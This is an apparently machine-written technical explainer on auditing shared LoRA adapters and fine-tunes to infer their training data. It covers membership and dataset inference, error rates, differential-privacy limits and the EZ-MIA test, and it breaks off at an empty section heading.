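# Auditing open-weight fine-tunes to infer what data they were trained on

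## What an auditor of a shared fine-tune has and wants to know

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many people train such a model further on their own data and share the result on a model hub, a website that hosts model files, but they usually don't share the data. An auditor tries to work out what that data was from little more than the model file. The usual worry is that the uploader used prohibited data, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), private records or copyrighted works.

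In a typical case, the auditor has only a file of a few megabytes, posted on a hub under the name "Test model" with no account of its training data. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025) described more than 5,000 files like this. Civitai, a hub for image models, had banned models made to depict real people, and users copied the banned files to Hugging Face, a general-purpose hub, under names like "LORA". The new pages didn't show whose likeness a file would generate. The reporter could identify the files because two researchers at the University of Zurich had kept a list of the deleted models, with a hash (a short code computed from a file's exact contents) for each. A newly trained file has a new hash that won't be on any such list, so the auditor has to look inside the file.

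### The adapter and the weight difference

An uploader starts from a base model, which stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset and changes those numbers, producing a fine-tune. If W is a matrix in the base model and W' is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference is ΔW = W' − W, which anyone with both files can compute. This difference is the only trace of the new data that the auditor has, apart from whatever the uploader wrote in the file's header or description.

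In full fine-tuning the difference has as many numbers as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to avoid storing a fresh copy of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters for every task. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes W and learns two thin matrices whose product is the update:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. One GPT-3 matrix with d = k = 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B and A hold 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 together, which is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, so the total saving was larger, and the file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People share this small file, called a LoRA adapter, and whoever downloads it adds it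 to their own copy of the base model.

Multiplying B by any invertible r-by-r matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged, so two files can look unrelated and still contain the same adapter. Comparing the products is safer than comparing B and A separately. An uploader can add BA into W and share a full-sized model that doesn't look like an adapter. Subtracting the base model's weights recovers BA, up to rounding error.

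### What the auditor holds and lacks

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) describes what an attacker seeking private data from a published language-model adapter has to work with, and an auditor is in the same position. The auditor has the whole adapter and nearly always the base model too, because an adapter is useless without it and the model card (the description page on the hub) normally names it. With both on a private machine, the auditor can measure the loss on any text (how badly the model predicts it), the probability of each next word, and the gradients. The auditor doesn't have the training data, settings or log, doesn't know even the general subject of the data, and has no reason to expect help from the uploader.

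The file's header sometimes supplies part of the missing information. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) found that 21% of the image adapters they collected from a large hub came from training software that writes a detailed header, with the learning rate, information about the image dataset and the frequency of caption words. Another 45% came from software that records only the base model, a step count and a single trigger word. An uploader can falsify or remove any of this.

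An auditor checking whether a model was trained on CSAM is more limited, because they cannot run the model and look at its output. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that trying to generate such material is illegal in the United States and elsewhere, whatever the purpose. The auditor in that paper therefore has only the base weights and the adapter, not the training data or any output.

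### Kinds of prohibited data

The prohibitions exist for different reasons, which partly determine what an auditor can use for comparison. With CSAM, the law forbids the material itself. According to a UK government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, possessing or generating such images is illegal in the UK, whether they are real or synthetic, and offenders often work from pictures of real children. So only a few authorised bodies can keep a reference set of the images to test against. Suriyakumar and colleagues got access to CSAM-trained adapters through such bodies and never handled the images.

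Sexual images of real people made without their consent are a less clear-cut category. Hugging Face's rules, as 404 Media quotes them, ban sexual content "created without explicit consent", but no rule forbids a model of a real person as such. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, which somebody might want for satire. The training pictures may be ordinary publicity photographs. Proof that an adapter learned a certain actress's face would show whose likeness it produces, but not whether anyone broke a rule. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 downloadable model variants meant to depict identifiable people.

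Personal records are sensitive partly because a person's presence in a dataset can itself reveal something about them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a medical study, where taking part suggests that a person has the disease. Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require a lawful basis for using such records. Copyright law restricts copying a work without permission, but whether training on a work requires permission varies by country and is still disputed. In a copyright complaint, the complainant at least owns the work and can use it to test the fine-tune.

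The last category is the output of other companies' models. Some developers' terms of service forbid customers from using this output to train competing models, even if the text itself is harmless. Other people also post such text online, so an uploader can collect it without having agreed to those terms. Whether an uploader breached a contract depends on who generated the text and under which terms, and the weights contain no record of either.

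### Three questions about data, and one about capability

"Did they train on forbidden data?" bundles together questions that need different evidence.

A patient or a photographer wants to know whether the uploader trained on one particular record. Testing for this is called membership inference. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The auditor must already have the record to test it.

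A publisher with ten thousand articles cares more about whether the uploader trained on the collection than about any single article. Dataset inference tests this by pooling weak signals from many records. The auditor needs the collection and usually also a held-out set of records from the same source that were certainly not used in training.

A hub screening for CSAM has no particular record to test for and could not lawfully keep one, so it asks what kind of material the uploader used. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, call the general form of this property inference. In one of their examples, an auditor can infer from a classifier trained on bitcoin logs whether the machines that produced the logs had patches for two known security flaws. To answer this kind of question, the hub needs other fine-tunes whose training data is known,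 so that it can train a classifier to recognise those trained on the forbidden material. Suriyakumar and colleagues frame their task this way, labelling an adapter positive if its maker fine-tuned it directly on data from the forbidden category. A positive result does not identify any particular image or victim.

The model's capabilities are a separate matter from all of these. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so a model may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contained none. *Safety by Design*, from the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, treats this as a continuing risk even after companies have cleaned their datasets. So even if an auditor could lawfully obtain an output, it would not establish what was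 in the data. The law can also depend on capability. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet, describes a new offence that covers AI models optimised to create CSAM. Under a rule like that, evidence about training data helps show what somebody built the model for, but the training data is not itself the offence.

A language model can recite a long passage even if that exact passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages (a token is a word or part of one) that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping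 fragments remained in the data, and some passages, such as counting sequences, were predictable. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. They also fine-tuned a model to recite a text that shared no sequence of n consecutive tokens with the training set, for any reasonable n.

The 40% figure is a serious problem for a claim that somebody possessed one specific file, but it is less of a problem than it looks in most copyright disputes, where training on a near-duplicate is probably bad enough.

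### Error rates

Nearly every test produces a score, and the auditor flags each case (a record or a whole model) that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of guilty cases flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

Researchers often summarise the trade-off with the AUROC, which is the chance that a random guilty case scores above a random innocent one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. This number can hide what an auditor needs to know, as two invented tests, each run on 1,000 innocent and 1,000 guilty cases, illustrate.

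| Score | Innocent (both tests) | Guilty, test A | Guilty, test B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 500 | 200 | 305 |
| Middle | 300 | 300 | 183 |
| High | 200 | 500 | 122 |
| Very high | 0 | 0 | 390 |

In test A, the guilty case scores higher than the innocent one in 55% of pairings and ties in 29%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.55 + 0.29/2 = 0.695. In test B, 39% of guilty cases score higher than every innocent one and the other 61% score no differently from innocent cases, so the AUROC is also 0.39 + 0.61/2 = 0.695.

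At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a test may flag one of the thousand innocent cases. Test B then flags at least 390 guilty cases. Test A has 500 guilty and 200 innocent cases in its highest band, and if it can't distinguish them within that band, a threshold that flags one innocent case flags only two or three guilty ones.

Real tests with similar AUROCs can also differ widely at low false-positive rates. Jebreel and Sánchez trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, and tried to identify which pictures they had used. A simple test with one threshold for all pictures had an AUROC of 0.70, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate it found only 0.098% of the training pictures, which is no better than chance. Another test, which allows for how each picture scores on models trained without it, had an AUROC of 0.72 and found 6.0% at the same false-positive rate. These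 were classifiers trained from scratch, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuned generators.

A membership test can beat chance overall by recognizing non-members, as Carlini and colleagues showed when they made the case for judging tests at low false-positive rates. Their simple test, which treats low loss as a sign of membership, was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members. It correctly labeled all of the 1% of pictures with the highest loss as non-members, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, where the evidence of membership should have been strongest. Such a test can clear someone of training on a picture but can't support an accusation. This is a reason for caution about LoRA-Leak, where Ran and colleagues report only AUROC, up to 0.775 under conservative training settings, because that number doesn't show whether a flag would support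 an accusation.

Even a low false-positive rate does not tell a hub how many of its flags are right. That is the predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are in fact guilty, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of all examined cases that are guilty:

predictive value = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The worst false-positive rate that Suriyakumar and colleagues report is for adapters for the image model FLUX.1-dev, where their classifier caught all 74 CSAM adapters and wrongly flagged 4.21% of the innocuous ones. If a hub screened 10,000 adapters and 10 were CSAM adapters (the true proportion is unknown), a classifier with those rates would flag all 10 along with about 421 innocuous ones, so roughly one flag in 43 would be right. If 100 were CSAM adapters, about one flag in five would be right. With 10 CSAM adapters and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, half the flags would be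 right. One in 43 may be good enough to decide what a trained reviewer looks at first, but it is far too low to justify naming an uploader to the police.

The same thing happens with single records. Jebreel and Sánchez ran a strong membership test on classifiers trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. On average, 91% of the records it flagged were members when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% were when one in a hundred was. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% but got 0.033%, because they had to set the threshold using models other than the one under test. An auditor of a stranger's adapter has the same problem, and usually lacks comparison models trained the same way.

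## What a statistical test on a model can prove about its training data

Suppose a photographer claims that somebody trained an image adapter on one of her pictures, citing the adapter's unusually low loss on it. The uploader replies that the loss would have been just as low without the picture. To rebut this, the photographer needs to know what losses adapters trained without her picture have on it, and how often such an adapter would have a loss that low by chance.

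### The accusation as a hypothesis test

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, put this formally. Call the suspect data x, which can be one record or a whole collection. Imagine that the developer has gathered a dataset containing x and flips a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. Under the null hypothesis the developer deleted x and trained the model f on everything else. Under the alternative the developer kept it. The auditor chooses a statistic T(f, x), such as the model's loss on x, and a range S of incriminating values. The false-positive rate is then

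FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], taken over models f trained without x.

Here the data x is fixed and the randomness comes from training. To measure the false positive rate directly, an auditor would train many models without x and find the fraction that the test flags as trained on x.

Researchers often use an easier check. They run the test on one finished model, using many records they know are non-members, and count the flags. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example to show that this check can badly underestimate the rate of false accusations. Suppose that, by chance, half of the models trained without a record x have a loss of 0 on x and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other non-member. An auditor who accuses a developer of training on x whenever the loss on x is below 0.5 will wrongly accuse half of all innocent developers. But the check on other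 non-members will produce no false positives.

### Large pretrained models

Nobody outside the company can retrain a model like the ones behind ChatGPT with the disputed data left out. An outside auditor doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training even with both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference cannot soundly prove that such a model was trained on the disputed data, and that better tests won't help, because the auditor would still have no models trained without that data to compare it with.

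The most common substitute is to use records published after the model's training cutoff as the non-members. Later records differ from earlier ones in topic and style, so a test can separate the two groups without detecting membership. Taking the suspect records from just before the cutoff and the non-members from just after it reduces this difference, but the test can then support claims only about data from around that date. It can also fail entirely if the developer scraped a website a year before the official cutoff, because the suspect records from that site would be too recent to be in the scrape.

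Another substitute is to have an author compare the published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. They imagine that J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, with every excerpt of the books removed, would still assign a far higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version than to the "Leo Osborne" version, so the test would flag a developer who had never used the books.

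One design needs no retraining. The owner draws x at random from a known set of alternatives before publishing it, and later ranks all the alternatives by the model's loss. If the developer never used x, and the choice of x had no influence on the other training data, then x is no more likely than any other alternative to rank near the top, so the chance that it ranks among the top k out of N is at most k/N. With a random nine-digit number attached to a news article, a rank in the top 1,000 gives a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. This is why planted canaries, watermarks and long verbatim extractions are sounder proof than ordinary membership inference. But canaries and watermarks must be added before the data is copied, so they can't help a photographer whose pictures are already online.

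### Comparison models for a fine-tune

Much of the argument against testing large models is that they are expensive to train and that details of their training are secret. Fine-tunes are cheaper to train, and less about them is secret. An auditor who has the base model can train adapters without the disputed data and compare the suspect adapter with them.

The standard method is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, from Carlini and colleagues. In Jebreel and Sánchez's version, the attacker trains 256 comparison models, each on a random half of the available records, so that each record is in the training data of 128 models and not the other 128. The attacker fits one bell curve to a record's scores on the models trained with it and another to its scores on the rest, then checks under which curve the suspect model's score is more likely. When the suspect model is a fine-tune, the comparison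 models start with the same exposure to any record the base model had already seen, so that exposure doesn't count as evidence against the uploader.

The auditor still doesn't know the rest of the fine-tuning set, and this matters a lot. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the last 50-billion-token stage in the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developer publishes its data and training order. They formed pairs of similar documents and replaced some of the original text with one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip. The control was the developer's own run, which was identical except that it kept the original text.

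The test compares how probable a document is under the suspect model and under a reference model. For documents inserted once, the AUROC was 0.767 with the exact twin as the reference. It was 0.745 with a model trained on the twin's data in a different random order, so chance variation between training runs is a small obstacle. It fell to 0.603 when the only reference was the checkpoint from which the training stage had started, which is the comparison an auditor makes when they have only a fine-tune and its base model.

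Training on some documents also makes similar documents more probable. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from the preprint site arXiv. Relative to the twin, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for arXiv papers they had *not* inserted, and by only 0.023 more for papers they had. So if a fine-tune predicts a certain physics paper much better than the base model does, the most likely explanation may be that the uploader trained on other physics papers. The sizes of these effects will differ for a typical fine-tune, where the dataset is small and training often passes over it several times. Repetition strengthens the effect on each training record, but presumably also the effect on similar records.

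Attacks work less well when the comparison models are trained on the wrong kind of data. In one experiment in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), every individual attack became significantly weaker when the comparison models and the target model learned from different sources of pictures. Even with matching data, the results are less stable for fine-tunes. Jebreel and Sánchez also attacked image classifiers that they had fine-tuned from a pretrained model. When one candidate in ten was a member, an average of 71% of flagged records were members, compared with 91% for classifiers trained from scratch. The standard deviation across the fine-tuned models was 30 percentage points, so an auditor with only one adapter to judge can't tell whether the attack worked well on it.

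Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*. They treat retraining with random inclusion as a randomised trial, and testing a finished model as an observational study, in which the records used in training may already differ from those left out. To show how such differences inflate results, they trained a LoRA adapter on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The membership test had an AUROC above 0.95 when the non-members were second-term Trump titles, but only about 0.6, its real strength, when they were held-back Biden titles. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the Biden members from the Trump non-members and used it to give more weight to the non-members that most resembled members, which lowered the inflated AUROC to about 0.6 as well.

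The correction requires overlap, which means that every kind of suspect record must have some chance of being matched with a similar non-member. It also corrects only average effects. The effect on a single record cannot be identified, because nobody can observe the same record both in and out of one model's training data (Even et al.).

An auditor of a fine-tune can report how often the test would flag an adapter that wasn't trained on the disputed data, but only under an assumption about the rest of the training data. The photographer's auditor could train comparison adapters on other photographers' pictures of the same actress, then on a broader mix, and report the highest false-positive rate found. Zhang and colleagues would still say that fine-tuning on a known dataset establishes a low false-positive rate only for those particular models, datasets and targets. That is right if the aim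 is to prove a case in court, but a hub choosing what to review can accept weaker evidence.

### Look-alike records

Even an auditor with good comparison models can wrongly conclude that a record was in the training data. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial in which an auditor gives the judge a list of pictures that a company allegedly trained on, along with a low measured false-positive rate. The company then looks for pictures that closely resemble the listed ones but that everybody agrees it never used, and asks the judge to run the auditor's test on those.

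Rezaei and Liu tried this on small image classifiers, taking the look-alikes from a larger public collection. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one test at its strictest setting flagged 0.003% of ordinary non-members but around 5% of the look-alikes, a rate about 1,800 times as high. On the same classifier, LiRA flagged 0.034% of ordinary non-members and about 1% of the look-alikes. An expert witness who gave 0.003% as the first test's error rate would therefore have greatly understated it for look-alikes. Rezaei and Liu conclude that these tests can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them was in the training data.

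Forensic scientists also have to estimate how often a match is false. Rezaei and Liu note that DNA analysts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant population, because genetic variants differ in frequency between ethnic groups. In studies of firearm matching, examiners' false-positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% when the study designers stopped guaranteeing that the right gun was among the samples.

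The problem is much worse for text with near-duplicates, according to *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A record may be absent from the training data while a slightly different version is present, but auditors normally set their threshold using models trained on neither. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 128 copies of the language model Pythia-2.8B on different combinations of 200 news articles and their near-duplicates, such as syndicated copies with small edits. They set LiRA to a false-positive rate of 1%, but when the training data held near-duplicates of an article and not the article itself, the test flagged the article 99.7% of the time. The false-positive rate for articles without near-duplicates stayed close to 1%.

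The overall false-positive rate depends on how many innocent records have a near-duplicate in the training data. If one in ten does, the real rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 10.9%, and the auditor can't tell this from the calibration. For a LoRA fine-tune of another model, with a simpler test and less similar duplicates, the false-positive rate was 37% instead of the intended 5%. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original raised it only to 10%.

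An auditor can set the threshold for the worse situation, but then the test finds few members. In the news experiment, a simple loss threshold had flagged 88% of the absent articles with near-duplicates. Lowering that rate to 5% cut the share of members found from 99% to 17% where near-duplicates were also in the training data, and from 34% to zero where they weren't. The auditor would also need most of the variants. In a test with families of eight, the error rate returned to near its target only when the comparison models included at least four of them.

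Liu and colleagues recommend that an auditor who can't rule out near-duplicates report only that the model was exposed to the record or something very like it. Their tests detected near-duplicates with an AUROC of 0.98. This broader finding may satisfy a news publisher, but it is less useful to the photographer if a colleague stood next to her and took nearly the same picture.

### A rival account from the accused

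A developer accused of training on a particular record can also respond with a training log that leaves the record out but leads, within a small tolerance, to the same weights. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes this method. Anyone can check the log by recomputing its steps, and if it passes, the developer can say that the model could have arisen without the record. Kong and colleagues produced such logs for at least 98.8% of the training records in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% in CIFAR-10. The method didn't work for outliers, records unlike the rest of the data, because nothing else in the dataset could replace them.

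How much this matters depends on how much error a verifier allows, and some must be allowed because repeating a computation on different hardware gives slightly different numbers. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured that ordinary error and found that existing methods of making such logs often leave discrepancies several orders of magnitude larger, so a careful verifier would reject the logs. They leave open whether better methods could succeed, though they suspect that an exact match is computationally infeasible.

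The defence is also incomplete because a log written afterwards to fit the weights shows at most that an innocent history is possible. It doesn't show how often innocent training would produce such a suspicious score, which is what the false-positive rate measures. Most hobbyists who post an adapter won't have kept a log, so a hub that required one would be asking for something innocent uploaders often don't have.

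An accusation that a model was trained on a particular record is probably most secure when the record is unusual. Few similar records exist that could make the test give a wrong result, and Kong and colleagues could not construct an alternative account of the training for such records.

### The ceiling that differential privacy sets

Some training methods limit what any test can find, however good the comparison models. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one record has little influence on the result of training. The usual method limits how much each record can contribute to an update and adds random noise. Formally, training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

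Pr[trained with x, the model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[trained without x, the model is in S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Now let S be the set of all models that an auditor's test would flag for x. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

If a model was trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ near zero, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of members. This holds even if the auditor knows every other record in the training set and has unlimited computing power. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because with δ at zero, a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most 2.7. A record with a 1% prior chance of membership therefore has at most about a 2.7% chance after a flag.

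The ceiling rises quickly as the guarantee weakens. At ε = 4 it is about 5.5% for the same false-positive rate, and by ε = 7 there is practically no ceiling. The guarantee also protects single records much better than collections. Removing ten records one at a time applies the inequality ten times, which replaces e^ε with e^(10ε). At ε = 1 that is a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee does almost nothing to stop a test that pools ten records. It does not protect the overall subject of a large dataset at all.

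Few uploaders are likely to train with differential privacy by accident. According to Jebreel and Sánchez, the guarantee is meaningful at ε of 1 or below, but it takes much more computation and makes the model less accurate, which has restricted its use. Auditors can also use the inequality to check their own methods. When Even and colleagues trained a simple model with differential privacy and tested it using mismatched non-members, the measured detection rate exceeded the inequality's ceiling, which no real membership signal could do. The inequality can also expose a false privacy claim, because a measured detection rate implies a lower limit on ε. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives such a limit from a membership test with a fixed false-positive rate.

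When a test finds so few members, a negative result is very weak evidence that a record was not in the training data. At the ceiling for ε = 1, an unflagged record is almost exactly as likely to be a member as it was before the test. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators of the kind people share on Hugging Face, warns that a negative result does not prove that a picture was excluded from training.

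### Testing thousands of records at once

A picture agency will test many images, and some may match by chance. If it tests 10,000 images against an adapter whose maker used none of them, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% for each, it should expect 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false hits. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. An agency that shows a court its ten best matches without mentioning the other 9,990 images therefore hasn't shown that the maker used any of its images.

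The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false hit below 1%, each of the 10,000 tests needs a false-positive rate of one in a million. An auditor would probably struggle to verify a rate that low. With 128 comparison models trained without a given picture, the lowest rate above zero that the auditor can observe for that picture is one in 128. Any lower estimate relies on the fitted bell curve being accurate far out in its tail.

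A less demanding approach accepts some false hits but limits their share. Two papers from 2025, *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, adapt it to training data. The standard procedure gives each record a p-value, the probability that a non-member (a record not used in training) would score at least as high, and sorts the records from the smallest p-value to the largest. It then finds the last position k at which the p-value is no more than q × k/m, where m is the number of records and q is the tolerated share of false hits, and flags every record up to that position. The limit holds only if the non-members used to compute the p-values resemble the non-members under test, so look-alikes and near-duplicates can invalidate it.

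The procedure may also flag nothing. Banaei and colleagues applied it with q at 5%, using the exact twin that no real auditor would have. Their basic test flagged no documents, even when half the candidates were members. A refined version, which accounts for the noise in each document's score, flagged on average 54 of 4,832 members when half the candidates were members, and essentially none when 5% were. Setting separate thresholds for each source helped with short question-and-answer posts but much less with long papers.

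The agency could instead test whether the total number of hits is higher than it would expect from an adapter that wasn't trained on its pictures. Even forty hits where it expected ten could have an innocent explanation, because the errors may not be independent. If the agency's pictures share a style, and one innocent adapter in twenty learned that style from somebody else's pictures, that adapter might produce 200 false hits while the other nineteen produce none, which still averages ten. The agency can distinguish a shared style from training on its pictures by comparing them with similar pictures that the uploader certainly didn't use. Pooling is powerful with such a comparison. Using the exact twin as reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting the inserted ones at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 87 pairs with only the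 starting checkpoint as reference.

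## Experiments on detecting single training records

The accuracy of membership tests on fine-tuned language models ranges from near certainty to chance, and the uploader's training method explains much of the difference. Most of the evidence comes from text models, because researchers can fine-tune them cheaply and know exactly which records went into the training.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually fine-tune a model on a random part of one dataset and hold back an equal number of records. They then score both groups. Because the split is random, the groups don't differ systematically in date, topic or style, so a consistent difference in scores must come from the training.

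In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) used 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members from each of several datasets, mostly passages of exactly 128 tokens. They trained for three epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and kept the model version that did best on 500 further passages. A false-positive rate of 1% means setting the threshold so that it flags 100 of the 10,000 non-members. Zhang and colleagues warned that this easier kind of check can understate the rate of false accusations.

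### Loss and the base model

The simplest score is the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token given the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that a text was a member of the training set. But a nursery rhyme has a low loss under almost any language model, even one that wasn't fine-tuned on it. When Ilić and colleagues fully fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection, a loss threshold found only 4.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

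Subtracting helps with the nursery rhyme:

score(x) = loss of x under the base model − loss of x under the fine-tune

The base model could already predict the rhyme easily, so the rhyme's score stays near zero. On the same WikiText model, this score raised the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.810, but the share of members found at 1% false positives rose only to 5.2%. It did better on XSum, a collection of news articles, where it found 14.7% of members, compared with 5.5% for plain loss.

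Another family of scores uses only the least likely tokens in a text. Min-K% takes the K% of tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities. An unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, while training on a text tends to make its least likely words more likely. A refinement, Min-K%++, also considers how the model spreads its probability over all the other possible next tokens.

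Published rankings of these scores conflict. Ran and colleagues found Min-K%++ the best of their attacks on LoRA fine-tunes of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. On the AG News dataset, it had an AUROC of 0.735, against 0.648 for plain loss. Ilić and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2 on AG News, but Min-K%++ did worse than plain loss in their tests, at 0.639 against 0.691. Neither paper explains the reversal. Ran and colleagues trained on single articles wrapped in a classification question, while Ilić and colleagues joined articles together and cut the result into equal pieces. This difference in formatting may change which words are surprising. Before trusting any ranking, an auditor should probably test several scores on their own fine-tunes, using data formatted as the suspect's probably was.

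### More reference models

LiRA replaces the single base model with many comparison models. Ilić and colleagues describe it as the standard for high-precision tests but didn't run it, because it can take hundreds of models. Ran and colleagues include an attack they call LiRA, but it uses only the base model for comparison, so it is the same as the subtraction above.

They did try two other single reference models for the AG News fine-tunes, one fine-tuned on a different news dataset and the other on text they had prompted the suspect model to write. Both generally worked less well than the untouched base model. Ilić and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Their own test had an AUROC of 0.895 with the base model as reference, 0.891 with a model trained on the suspect's output and 0.864 with one trained on Wikipedia.

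Better comparison models can still help. Banaei and colleagues got much better results with an exact twin of the suspect model than with its starting checkpoint. But a single badly matched reference model seems to be less useful than the base model, which the auditor doesn't have to train. Identifying the right base model also matters. The AUROC for GPT-2-XL fell from 0.895 to 0.789 when the reference was a smaller relative of GPT-2.

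### EZ-MIA: looking where the model is wrong

Ilić and colleagues call their own test EZ-MIA, for "error zone". It uses the same two models as the subtraction but ignores every token that the fine-tune predicts correctly. The auditor does the following:

1. Run the text through the fine-tune and the base model, and record the probability that each gives to every actual next token.
2. Keep only the positions where the fine-tune's top guess is wrong.
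3. At each of these, compute δ, the log-probability under the fine-tune minus the log-probability under the base model.
4. Add up the positive values of δ to get P, and the sizes of the negative ones to get N.
5. Flag the text if P/N is above the threshold.

Take the invented sentence "Marta repaid the loan in herring", treating each word as a token and starting from the second.

| Next word | Base model | Fine-tune | Fine-tune's top guess | δ |
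| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| repaid | 0.010 | 0.020 | wrong | +0.69 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.60 | right | ignored |
| loan | 0.20 | 0.16 | wrong | −0.22 |
| in | 0.40 | 0.30 | wrong | −0.29 |
| herring | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | wrong | +1.10 |

P is 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79 and N is 0.22 + 0.29 = 0.51, so the score is about 3.5. The fine-tune still assigns "herring" a low probability, but it is three times what the base model assigned. Doubling every δ would leave the score at 3.5, so a text full of rare words doesn't get a high score just because all its changes are large.

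Correct predictions are discarded because training usually pushes them less. Each training step on a text raises the model's raw score for the right next token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.98, the push is 0.02, and if p is 0.01, the push is 0.99. Only members get this push directly, while non-members change only because the model learned from other texts. In the WikiText experiment, fine-tuning moved the right token up the model's ranking at 69% of the wrongly predicted positions in members and 52% in non-members. At correctly predicted positions, the figures were 32% and 28%.

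For GPT-2 on WikiText, EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate and 14.0% at 0.1%. SPV-MIA, the best earlier method in the comparison, identified 17.5% and 1.8%. SPV-MIA also needs far more computation, with about 42 runs through a model per text instead of EZ-MIA's two, plus a reference model trained on the suspect model's output.

The test also works without the ratio P/N. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2-XL, the share of wrongly predicted positions where the probability rose had an AUROC of 0.904, slightly above 0.895 for P/N. Using correctly predicted positions instead lowered the AUROC to 0.797.

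The test is more likely to wrongly flag short texts. When Ilić and colleagues examined mistakes at a looser threshold, the wrongly flagged non-members averaged 94 tokens, while non-members in general averaged 363. A very short text has few positions to average over, so one word that the base model predicted unusually badly can produce a high score. They also recommend treating a text as a member if the fine-tune predicts every word correctly, since the score is then undefined. This didn't happen with any of their 2,000 test texts. The rule would be a bad basis for an accusation, because the base model may already have memorized the text, as it might a standard software licence.

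### Counting windows instead of averaging

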